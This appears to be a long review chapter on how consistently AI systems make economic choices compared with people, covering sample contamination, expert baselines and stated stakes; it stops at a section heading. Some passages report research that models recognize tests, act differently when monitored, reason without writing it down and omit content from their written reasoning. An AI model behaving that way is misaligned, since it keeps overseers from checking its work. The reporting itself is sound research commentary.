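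AI-generated answers in a human sample distort a comparison between people and AI more than ordinary noise does, because they make the two groups look more alike. Suppose people average 0.88 on a budget task and AI systems average 0.99. If AI produces a fifth of the supposedly human answers, the human baseline rises to 0.902, and the measured gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.088.

Excluding inconsistent or careless respondents makes AI contamination of a sample worse. Suppose people filled in 800 of 1,000 lottery lists and AI filled in the other 200. If 15 percent of the people switch more than once and the AI never does, the measured rate of multiple switching is 12 percent. Dropping these 120 people raises the AI's share of the sample from 20 to almost 23 percent. An attention check that careless people fail and AI passes has the same effect.

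Running the study in a supervised room largely prevents participants from letting a language model choose for them, but it limits the sample to people who are willing and able to come. Older data are another option, because the Dutch and Berkeley participants made their choices years before language models could have made them.

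## Whether experts choose more consistently

If an AI system will advise people on medicine or investment, experts seem a more natural human baseline than students or the general public. But there are different kinds of expertise. A sports-card dealer has practised trading, a futures trader takes financial risks for a living, and a philosopher may have spent decades studying the rules that choices ought to follow. Practice at a particular kind of decision seems to weaken at least one systematic violation of those rules. There is much less evidence that a profession, or knowledge of the rules, makes people more consistent.

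### Sports-card traders

Many people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. To test for it without prices, an experimenter can randomly give half the participants one good and half another, then offer everyone a swap. About half will get the good they like less, whichever good is more popular, so without an endowment effect about half should swap. When Jack Knetsch tried this in 1989 with mugs and chocolate bars, only about one in ten did.

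John List published a similar test in 2003, using sports memorabilia and people in the sports-card market. The least experienced swapped about as rarely as Knetsch's participants. Those who made at least six trades a month, typically over several years, showed no significant endowment effect. Engelmann and Hollard (2009) point out in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"* that this doesn't prove the frequent traders learned anything from trading, since people who don't mind parting with their possessions may simply trade more.

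To separate selection from learning, List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, recruited 60 people who didn't normally trade from a show near Chicago. List encouraged a randomly chosen half to trade by giving them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, plus a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made, and then tested both groups again with new goods.

| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
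|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10% | 34% | 55% |
| Not encouraged | 13% | 11% | 21% |

List chose at random who received the cards, so selection can't easily explain why the encouraged group swapped so much more. But only 29 people in each group took the February test, and List acknowledges that people he had rewarded for trading may have felt they were supposed to trade.

People who decided by tossing a coin would also swap about 50 percent of the time. The test can therefore show that a systematic violation has disappeared, but not that experienced traders' choices contain little noise.

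Engelmann and Hollard found a much faster way to remove the endowment effect. They had 74 participants, mostly economics students in Martinique, trade goods such as coffee and rice for three rounds of up to five minutes each. In some sessions, people could keep whatever they held at the end of a round. In others, they had to hand back their good unless they had swapped it. Afterwards, each person received either a DVD or a pack of copy paper and could exchange it in private for the other. The effect was still there after free trading but not after forced trading.

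The authors' explanation is that people overestimate the risks and costs of trading itself. People who are free to choose avoid the trades that would show them otherwise, so they learn slowly in an ordinary market. If this is right, experienced traders have learned specifically that swapping is usually harmless. The forced-trade sessions may also have taught people that these experimenters rewarded swapping.

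The endowment effect is harder to remove in the stock market. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, studied 1.5 million Indian investors who applied for shares in companies that were about to list on the exchange. When demand exceeded supply, a lottery decided who got the shares. Losers got their money back and could buy the same shares once trading began. At the end of the month after listing, 62 percent of winners held the stock, compared with 1 percent of losers. Among investors who had taken part in more than 30 of these offerings, winners still held 27 percent of their allotment, while losers held the equivalent of 7 percent. Trading costs and inattention don't seem to explain the gap, because it remained large among people who made more than 30 trades a month. However, experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the smaller gap among experienced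 investors could reflect selection.

### Whether market practice carries over to other choices

In another study, published in 2004, List gave sports-card traders the original mugs and chocolate bars. Engelmann and Hollard report that people who made 11 or more card trades a month showed a weaker endowment effect with these goods too. What they had learned therefore carried over to unfamiliar goods, although the task was still a swap.

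List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tried a harder test of carry-over using GARP, the same condition that the Berkeley and Dutch budget experiments tested. They approached children aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall that hosted sports-card shows. Each child chose between bundles of juice and chips from 11 sets, and received their choice from one of them. About 66 percent of the card-market participants satisfied GARP, compared with 34 percent of the other children.

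The gap is large for a task that has nothing to do with cards, but children who like trading may differ from other children in many ways. List and Millimet therefore gave a random group of the non-traders $25 worth of cards and repeated the test seven months later with gum and candy bars. Children who had received cards and traded with them averaged 2.85 violations, compared with 3.78 for those who had received none and did not trade. The difference was not significant (p = 0.32), even though the comparison favored the market explanation by leaving out eight children in the second group who had started trading on their own. Only 104 of the original 277 children came back, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

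After adjusting statistically for who entered the market and who returned, the authors conclude that market experience makes people more consistent. The published version of *The Market*, with more than 800 participants, reaches the same conclusion. The random gift alone is only weak evidence for it. Even the children whom the gift drew into the market had about twice as many violations as the established traders, who averaged 1.32. Either becoming that consistent takes longer than seven months, or much of the original gap came from selection.

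### Futures traders and students

Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, expected professional traders to do better than card collectors. They recruited 54 people who worked on the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, and 64 students at the University of Maryland. The final version of the paper appeared in 2005.

A loss-averse person gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Economists call this myopic loss aversion if the person also judges each bet separately instead of considering the whole series. Participants in the experiment received 100 units in each of nine rounds and decided how much to bet. They had a one-in-three chance of gaining 2.5 times their bet and otherwise lost it. One group placed a bet and saw the result in every round. The other group chose one amount to bet in each of the next three rounds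 and saw only the combined result.

Let δ be the weight that a person puts on a loss relative to an equal gain. A single bet of one unit is attractive if

(1/3)(2.5) − (2/3)δ > 0, so δ < 1.25

Over three rounds, the person can win three times, twice, once or not at all, for total results of +7.5, +4, +0.5 or −3. The block of three is attractive if

(1/27)(7.5) + (6/27)(4) + (12/27)(0.5) − (8/27)(3δ) > 0, so δ < 1.56

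Someone with δ = 1.4 would therefore turn down each bet on its own but accept the same three bets together.

| Average bet | Results every round | Results every three rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | about 45 | about 75 | about 30 |
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |

The way the experimenters grouped the bets affected the traders more than twice as much as it did the students. Most of the clear evidence for this comes from the three-round condition, where traders bet significantly more than students. Traders bet less than students in the round-by-round condition, but that difference could have been due to chance. The group of "traders" also included clerks and exchange staff, though Haigh and List found no significant difference between them and the rest of the group. Each person saw only one version of the task, so the experiment shows a systematic effect across the group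 but doesn't show whether any individual was inconsistent.

People at the same exchange showed a related pattern at work, so the game being unlike their job might not fully explain why the traders did worse. CFA Institute's *Aurora Borealis* (2005) summarizes a study in which traders took above-average risks in the afternoon after 31.2 percent of losing mornings and 27 percent of profitable ones. The gap is small, but it appeared in decisions they made every day with real money.

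The same profession did better on a different task. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, had Chicago professionals and students draw conclusions from private information and other people's decisions. The professionals were better at judging how informative those decisions were. They also behaved the same whether they were earning gains or avoiding losses, whereas the students behaved as if losses mattered more.

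Professionals did not generally choose more consistently than other people in these studies. Finance professionals in the experiment by Hackethal and colleagues switched back and forth on a lottery list about as often as students did. In a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues, intelligence analysts were more likely than students to change their answer to a question about a deadly disease when its wording changed.

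### Philosophers

Unlike traders, philosophers practise logical argument, and many of them know the standard test questions and have published on the principles behind them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether this expertise protects them from order effects, using moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to send it towards one person instead. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into its path.

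People who read the pushing case first tend to judge the two cases alike, while people who start with the switch more often say that pushing is worse. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the comparison groups, and it also affected which principles they endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading the switch case first, but only 46 percent did after reading the pushing case first. When the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to sway people in the same direction, the figures for ethics specialists with doctorates were 62 and 29 percent.

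A larger experiment, published in 2015, was a better test of whether expertise helps. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 philosophers with 921 academics from other fields. They added a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 800 people. Participants chose between a program that would save 200 of them and one with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. The researchers described the outcomes to some participants as lives saved and to others as deaths. They also used a similar problem about a nuclear accident.

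| Share choosing the risky program | Described as deaths | Described as lives saved | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The framing effect was slightly larger among philosophers, but the difference was not significant. Half the participants had to wait before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long, but the wording affected them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who knew the problems, claimed expertise in them or said they already had stable opinions.

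Other researchers have suggested that these answers are reasonable, because "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200", and "600 will die" could mean "at least 600". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then matter just as much in the second problem a person reads, but people's second answers were closer to an even split, perhaps because they were trying to match their first.

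The effect on principles did not recur in the larger experiment, where 59 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect when the switch case came first and 62 percent when it came second. Only 66 of the philosophers were in conditions close to the original and hadn't heard of the earlier research, which is too few for a proper comparison. The order and framing effects on individual cases are much better established.

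### Explaining the rule

The clearest example of an expert breaking a rule is Leonard Savage. He built a theory of rational choice around the sure-thing principle, which, like the independence axiom, rules out the Allais pattern. In 1952, Allais gave Savage a set of hypothetical lotteries, and Savage's choices violated the principle. Savage thought it over, decided his choices had been a mistake and changed them, whereas Allais thought the principle was mistaken.

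In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage had. They gave 29 people an Allais problem, showed them an argument for the opposite choice and let them choose again. Violations were still the most common response. But the choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small for much statistical analysis.

A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 participants violated the principle. They then read Savage's case for it, and 32 changed to consistent choices. The 87 who had obeyed the principle read Allais's case against it, and 33 changed to a violation. After the reading, 61 participants violated the principle, almost the same number as before, even though 65 had switched.

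An explanation of the rule seemed to persuade many people, but the argument against it persuaded many others. Some people in both groups would probably have changed their answers without reading anything, but we can't tell how many because no group repeated the choices without reading an argument. The first violations went in both directions about equally, as random errors would. After reflection, violations were no rarer but more systematic, with 50 of the 61 following the Allais pattern.

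In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then gave them the choices. About 83 percent picked the sure-thing principle, and three-quarters of those people then violated it. When they saw the conflict, 34 percent of the violators changed their choices, 16 percent gave up the rule, and the rest did neither. Evidently, people can know a rule and want to follow it but still fail to apply it reliably, at least in the short time an experiment allows.

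### Agreement with oneself and with other experts

These experiments compare groups, so they don't show how often one expert would answer the same question differently on another day. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen measured this in an experiment reported in 2007, in which seven experienced software professionals estimated how much work 60 programming tasks would take. Over three months, six of the tasks came up twice. On average, a person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71 percent. The correlation between the first and second estimates was 0.7, so the professionals were better at telling large tasks from small ones than at giving the same estimate twice.

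Experts can disagree with each other even when each one chooses consistently. If 70 percent of surgeons always recommend an operation for some condition and 30 percent never do, each surgeon is perfectly consistent, but two picked at random will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A study that reports only the 42 percent doesn't show whether an individual surgeon has stable preferences, so it can't provide a human baseline for choice consistency.

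### An AI system trained on expert writing

An AI system that learns from many experts' writing could reproduce their disagreements as its own inconsistency. If it recommended the operation in 70 percent of its answers, matching the surgeons as a group, it would contradict itself 42 percent of the time when someone asked twice. Always giving the majority answer would fix this problem but could create another. Suppose three equally common schools of thought rank treatments A, B and C as follows:

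- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three schools prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A system that gave the majority view on each pair would make cyclic choices, even though every expert had a consistent ranking.

A system could also score better than experts do when they face the problems themselves. Experts can revise their thinking before they publish it, and textbooks explain the standard problems along with the answers the theory recommends, which a system could learn. To find out whether it had learned more than those answers, a researcher would need problems with the same structure but unfamiliar wording and content, much as List and Millimet tested card traders on juice and chips.

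The expert baseline also has to come from the right kind of task. Professional philosophers are no less sensitive to wording than other academics, so comparing a system with them is not a harder test. Frequent card traders would be a more demanding baseline for swapping goods, because they have largely lost the endowment effect there, but their results are weak evidence of how consistently a doctor chooses between treatments.

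## What stakes can mean for an AI system

Researchers can raise the stakes of a choice for a person by making more money depend on it. An AI system keeps no earnings, so researchers usually describe a consequence in the prompt instead, such as money for a user or extra computing power for the system. These are stated stakes, and the researchers often don't intend to carry out the consequence they describe.

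When a study pays people, they care about the consequence, believe it will happen, and put in extra effort. Students in Nairobi who could earn a month's income cared about the money, had good reason to expect it, and took longer over the questions. But these three things don't always occur together. People would care about an imaginary fortune but don't expect to receive it, while an instruction to slow down, like the one Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers, adds effort without changing the consequences.

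A researcher can name any outcome in a prompt, but an AI system may not care about it in any sense. The researcher can also state that the outcome is real, but the system usually has no way to check. Effort is easier to get than concern for the outcome or belief that it is real, because the researcher can ask for it.

### Offers of pay

The most literal way to give an AI system stakes is to offer it money. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) did this with 23 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. The tasks included adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving a small sudoku. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. In one prompt the researchers promised $0.50 for every correct answer, and in another they said there was no pay. In two more they repeated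 these pay terms but told the model it was a human participant. The fifth, a control, mentioned neither pay nor a role.

The models got 68.1 percent of answers right without pay and 68.6 percent with it. When they had the role of a human participant, the figure was 68.6 percent either way. Each percentage covers 3,680 answers, so the margin of error on the half-point difference is about 2 points. The offer of pay had no detectable effect, and any average effect was probably small. (Some of the paper's p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the raw percentages support the same conclusion.)

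However, the experiment left little room for extra effort to improve accuracy. Every prompt, including the control prompt, which offered no pay, asked the model to be as accurate as possible. On four of the eight tasks, average accuracy under the control prompt was already at least 90 percent. Longer reasoning might have helped on the harder tasks, such as the sudoku, but the researchers limited each response, including the reasoning, to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and marked anything longer as wrong.

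Belotti and colleagues argue that language models cannot adjust their effort, because their architecture fixes the computation behind each query. The computation per token is roughly fixed, but a model that reasons before it answers can write a few dozen tokens or several thousand, so its computation per query can vary. The study shows that this offer of money didn't improve accuracy, which is a much narrower result than showing that nothing in a prompt could make a model do more computation.

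The paper also suggests offering pay as a way to catch participants who use AI in online studies, since models don't respond to incentives as people do. This would work badly for lottery lists, because ordinary payment hardly changes how consistently people answer them either.

### Outcomes that a model ranks highly

Money may be the wrong reward for an AI system. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first looked for outcomes that each model seemed to prefer, then offered those outcomes as rewards. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The choices were highly consistent, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94 percent of the answers on pairs that had not been used to fit them.

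The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers paired prompts that differed only in the outcome, taking one outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. The sponsor might save 60 people in one prompt and a single cockroach in the other. Three other models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes.

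The researchers also tried three other changes to the prompt. The table leaves out ties.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text judged better |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The confidence interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The plea for effort produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better texts and the judges could recognize them. Some of the gain may just come from length, since the plea made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favor longer texts, but the translations also became more fluent.

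Several further checks gave the same result. The difference in quality wasn't reliably larger when the two outcomes were further apart in a model's ranking. Zhou and Ackerman also repeated the essay task with reasoning turned on and still found no effect, so lack of time to consider the offer is unlikely to explain the result.

The drop in quality for harmful outcomes suggests that the models didn't entirely ignore the sponsor's offer. But the researchers deliberately picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop could be a trained reaction to certain topics rather than concern about what would happen if the essay won.

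The models chose between outcomes very consistently, yet the same outcomes had no effect on their work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices like these don't reveal desires that motivate a model's work. The models may instead have disbelieved the stakes, because a model has little reason to expect that its essay will save 60 people. Under either explanation, high choice consistency is poor evidence that a system has anything at stake. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show how much harder a person would work for a donation to a cause they prefer.

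### Token gambles

Stated stakes might still change what a model chooses, even if they don't change how well it works. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization Rethink Priorities, tested this with nine models and a made-up currency called tokens. The models chose between a sure amount and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. The researchers varied the sure amount, presented each choice separately, and estimated the certainty equivalent from how often the model took each amount. A model that gambled when offered a sure 9 tokens but accepted a sure 10 had a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral here.

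At first the tokens had no meaning. The researchers then added a short explanation that the final number of tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores (processing units) the model would receive or, in another version, how strongly its future responses would be steered towards helpful behavior. They repeated both versions with another AI as the recipient. When the recipient was a person, each token was worth $10. The researchers weren't trying to convince the models that anyone would deliver these things, so the prompts gave little reason to believe the stated consequences.

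The table shows how many tokens each certainty equivalent moved when the researchers added a consequence. Negative numbers mean more caution, and an asterisk marks a shift that was still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | GPU cores for itself | Steering for itself | Money for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51* | −1.06* | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.25* |
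| GPT-5.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.67* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.10 | −0.45* | −0.35* |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29* | −0.73* | +0.39* |
| GLM-5.2 | −0.14 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.06 | −0.32* | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | excluded | −0.10* |

With another AI's tokens included, 42 comparisons were usable. Twenty showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the sure amount. The other two had confidence intervals that included zero. GPT-5.6 didn't respond to any of the consequences.

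Only two of the shifts were larger than one token, both from Claude Opus 5 when steering was at stake. Smaller shifts are hard to interpret because they can come from a change in preference or from less consistent answers. If a model that had always turned down a sure 9 tokens began to accept them half the time, its certainty equivalent would fall by about half a token. It would look slightly more cautious, but if asked that question twice, it would give two different answers half the time.

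The clearest effect on consistency was in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In three cases, its choices were orderly until the researchers added a consequence. The model then sometimes became less likely to take the sure amount as that amount rose, which makes no sense if more tokens are better. The researchers excluded these cases because they couldn't estimate a meaningful certainty equivalent. Like excluding multiple switchers from human studies, this removes the evidence that matters most for consistency.

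Changing who received the tokens often affected the models' choices more than giving the tokens a use. With no consequence attached, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 1.82 tokens lower when it chose for a person than when it chose for itself, the largest reliable shift in the experiment. The certainty equivalents of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 also shifted by more than a token. The models may have been estimating how cautious a typical person would be. If so, their choices changed because they were choosing for someone else, even though the tokens' use stayed the same.

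### From ten dollars to ten million

Mikaelson and colleagues also gave six models coin flips with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each flip paid either half or one and a half times its average, so the largest paid either $5 million or $15 million. The risk premium is how much of the average payoff a model would give up for certainty.

| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
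| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

At the top of the range, Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. The other two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality across the whole range.

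Becoming more cautious as the stakes rise isn't a contradiction, as Holt and Laury's results with real prizes illustrated, and it would be sensible in a person. Suppose someone has $100,000 and values their total wealth by its logarithm. They would give up almost nothing to avoid the $10 gamble, but would accept about $8.7 million instead of the largest gamble, a risk premium of 13 percent. The frontier models' answers follow a similar pattern, although the models have no savings and wouldn't receive the prize.

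Llama 4 Maverick responded differently to stakes in another test in the same paper. When Mikaelson and colleagues gave it only the gambles themselves, with average payoffs between $4 and $200, it became clearly more cautious as the amounts grew. They estimate that it valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $123. This gamble has a wider spread, which accounts for part of the difference. The prompt may explain more of it, because in the test that went up to $10 million, the prompt included the gamble's average payoff. A model that relies on that number is less likely to become more cautious as the prizes grow.

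### Realistic decisions

People usually face risky choices in some context, so the researchers also wrote 13 short scenarios about decisions such as planting crops, choosing a medical treatment and managing an AI system's own resources. Each offered a choice between a sure result and an even chance of a better or worse one. Most models chose the option with the higher average outcome in most scenarios. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception and was strongly risk-averse in six of them. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only when managing a pension fund for teachers.

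An AI system may choose the cautious option in these scenarios for reasons other than a dislike of risk. In one scenario, the system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. The gamble averages 45, but Claude Opus 5 chose the certain 14. In its explanation, it rejected the idea that independence was worth maximizing and described oversight as a way to catch its errors. On that view, 80 is no better than 14, so a system could turn down the gamble without disliking risk. Researchers who use autonomy or GPU cores as stakes are assuming that the system prefers having more of them.

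Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, often gave no answer. The researchers left it out of their main analysis because a safety filter blocked so many responses, including every choice about its own tokens. In the autonomy scenario, the refusal rate was 89 percent when the gamble was listed first and 1 percent when the sure option was. A consistency figure based only on the remaining answers would depend heavily on the order of the options.

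Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested more directly whether describing consequences changes a choice. They gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas twice, once with only the two options and once with a description of the harm each option would cause. In one dilemma, a teacher must decide whether to report a friend who bullies students. In the longer version, the teacher will lose their job if they stay silent and lose the friendship if they report.

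Models reportedly gave the same answer to both versions in 73 to 97 percent of dilemmas. The 97 percent figure is based on only 58 dilemmas, and the range excludes one model that had nine usable pairs of answers. Among models with nearly complete data, the highest agreement was about 91 percent. The consequences therefore changed roughly a tenth to a quarter of most models' decisions.

These changes may still be consistent, because the longer version contains new information that could reasonably change someone's mind. They don't show a response to real stakes, since the text only describes what would happen and nobody carries out the decision. The study also didn't test rewording the dilemmas without adding consequences, so some of the changes may be reactions to the change in wording.

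### Sharp switching and expected value

When people choose between a gamble and a sure amount that rises, they usually switch to the sure amount gradually. They might take a low amount occasionally, a middling amount half the time and a high amount almost always. Most of the frontier models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested went from always gambling to always taking the sure amount within a single step. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched more gradually in several of the tests.

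Higher stakes can reduce the noise in human choices, but a model that already gives the same answer every time has no noise to reduce. Stated stakes can still change its preferences or make it contradict itself across different versions of a question, but they can't improve its consistency on repeated questions.

The researchers measured how much each model's certainty equivalent varied when they repeated or reworded the token gamble, so a higher score means a less stable model. Their figures show that Claude Opus 5 was less stable than the other frontier models, although they describe it as more stable. Across repeated answers, Opus 5's spread was 0.312 tokens, while GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 had spreads of 0.034 or less. Opus 5's certainty equivalent also moved by 1.459 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, which made no difference to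 the other three.

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models are more stable because they calculate each gamble's expected value, or average payoff, and choose the higher one. A calculation gives the same result however someone words the question. Results from OpenAI's full-size models fit this idea. Their answers became more stable as the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Older models were also closer to risk-neutral when they could reason in writing or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

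Older models could generally do the arithmetic, though. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and examined the written explanations for choices with the lower average payoff. In 11 of the 14 models, at least 93 percent of those explanations stated the gamble's expected value, and the value they gave was rarely wrong. The main change was how much weight the models gave the scenario. Among the replies that followed expected value, the share that didn't discuss the scenario rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. Written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the choices changed too, with context shifting half of the usable results in older models and under a third in newer ones.

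Another part of the study suggests that any clear rule can produce stable answers. In three scenarios, a bad result had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. The models' answers were cautious, but rewording the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 1 to 6 percent of the possible range. In three others, a bad result meant less of something, such as revenue, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 15 to 24 percent. A definite consequence may have made it obvious which rule to apply. This is tentative because there were only three scenarios of each kind, but it is the study's best evidence that stated stakes can make an AI system's choices more consistent.

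### Reasoning length as effort

The closest thing to effort in an AI system is how much reasoning it writes before it answers. People take longer when a large bonus is at stake, so a researcher could check whether a model writes more reasoning when the prompt describes serious consequences. Belotti and colleagues recorded how much text each model used, but compared the paid and unpaid prompts only on accuracy. Zhou and Ackerman found that a preferred outcome barely changed the length of the finished essays, but essay length doesn't show how long a model reasoned beforehand.

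Developers and users can often set how much a model reasons, whatever the stakes, which experimenters can't do with people. Belotti and colleagues, for example, chose the "high" setting where it was available. Experimenters can separate effort from stakes by fixing the reasoning setting while changing the stated consequence, then doing the reverse. Otherwise, a prompt about a large sum might lead to longer reasoning, which might change the answer. In older GPT models, reasoning moved choices towards risk neutrality, so more effort can change a model's measured preferences as well as its consistency.

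The length of written reasoning is also becoming a poorer measure of how much work a model does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned in December that models are getting harder to oversee. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to. A short answer to a high-stakes question may therefore involve a lot of computation that the model doesn't write down.

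### Suspicion of being tested

Economists' ban on deceiving participants helps people believe that the payments are real. AI researchers generally follow no such rule, and many of the consequences their prompts describe are not real. A model trained on published experiments may also have learned that such rewards are never delivered.

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025, cited by Mikaelson and colleagues) found that language models often recognize when they are being tested. Models may also have reason to expect an observer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that AI systems are commonly used to check each other's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical paper behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening, some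 faster than they had expected. The news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

If a model suspects that a question is a test, the stated stakes may matter less to it, or different stakes may replace them. It may treat $10 million as just a number and calculate the expected value. If it thinks the question is a safety test, it may give the cautious answer that a safety researcher would probably want. Claude Opus 5's refusal to gamble for more autonomy could be such an answer or could reflect a real preference for oversight, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

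Shafiei and colleagues found that models treated a person better when the question stated the person's race and gender outright, as fairness tests usually do, than when the models had to work out the same facts from a logic puzzle. Removing the labels raised the rate of decisions against the person by 4.4 percentage points on average. The rate also rose when the researchers counted only puzzles that the models had solved correctly. The researchers describe the models as behaving better when a question looks like a fairness test. But the models may not have concluded that they were being tested, since training could have taught them to respond carefully to the labels themselves.

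Mikaelson and colleagues added single sentences to the token gamble, saying, for example, that it was part of an AI safety evaluation, that the tokens were hypothetical, or that they were real. By their stability scores, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely varied across the added sentences. But those scores leave out the fifth of results that varied most, so they could miss a reaction to a few of the sentences. Claude Opus 5 varied by 0.907 tokens on the same measure. This figure doesn't show that Opus 5 was reacting to the stakes, because some of the added sentences were irrelevant remarks, such as that it was a Tuesday.

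### A response to consequences or an echo of human writing

A model that becomes more cautious when the prompt mentions $10 million could be responding to the consequence, representing a bad result as worse for someone and choosing the sure option to avoid it. It could also be reproducing how people write about large sums. Books, financial advice and published experiments describe many people who would gamble with $10 but not with their life savings, and a model could learn that pattern without treating the money as having any value.

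The choice of currency provides some evidence for imitation. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were less cautious when the same numbers referred to tokens instead of dollars, even though neither currency bought them anything. Human writing contains far more caution about dollars than about invented tokens. But the other models for which this comparison was possible treated the two currencies alike.

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B didn't become more cautious as the prizes rose to $10 million. If models had simply absorbed human caution from text, these two should have become more cautious too. Later training may explain the difference, because developers train frontier models to be careful when a decision could do harm. Mikaelson and colleagues mention both explanations but don't choose between them.

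The best evidence that models respond to consequences is that some responded differently to different ones. Where the effects of steering and GPU cores differed reliably, steering always produced more caution. One might expect this if a change to a model's own behavior mattered more than extra hardware. But developers also train models to treat changes to their behavior as sensitive, so the wording alone could have made the models more cautious. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, outcomes that the models ranked highly had no effect on their work.

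To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change the consequence without changing the wording of the question. They could give an AI agent a real budget of computing time that it needs to finish a task, then let its choices raise or lower that budget. In a matched version, the prompt would be identical but the agent's choices wouldn't affect the budget. If the agent chose differently in the two versions after enough rounds to observe the results, the wording of the original prompt couldn't explain the difference. This still wouldn't show that the agent cared about computing time for its own sake, since it would need the time to do what its user had asked.

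## How published comparisons chose their human baseline

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of a language model with people on budget choices. (The supermarket study is a separate paper whose first author is also named Chen.) The researchers recruited their own human sample, and later work has reused both their design and their human data. Their main result is that GPT chose more consistently than people. However, the size of the difference depends heavily on which people GPT is compared with, and people were more consistent in two of the three formats the researchers tested.

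### GPT-3.5 and a US sample

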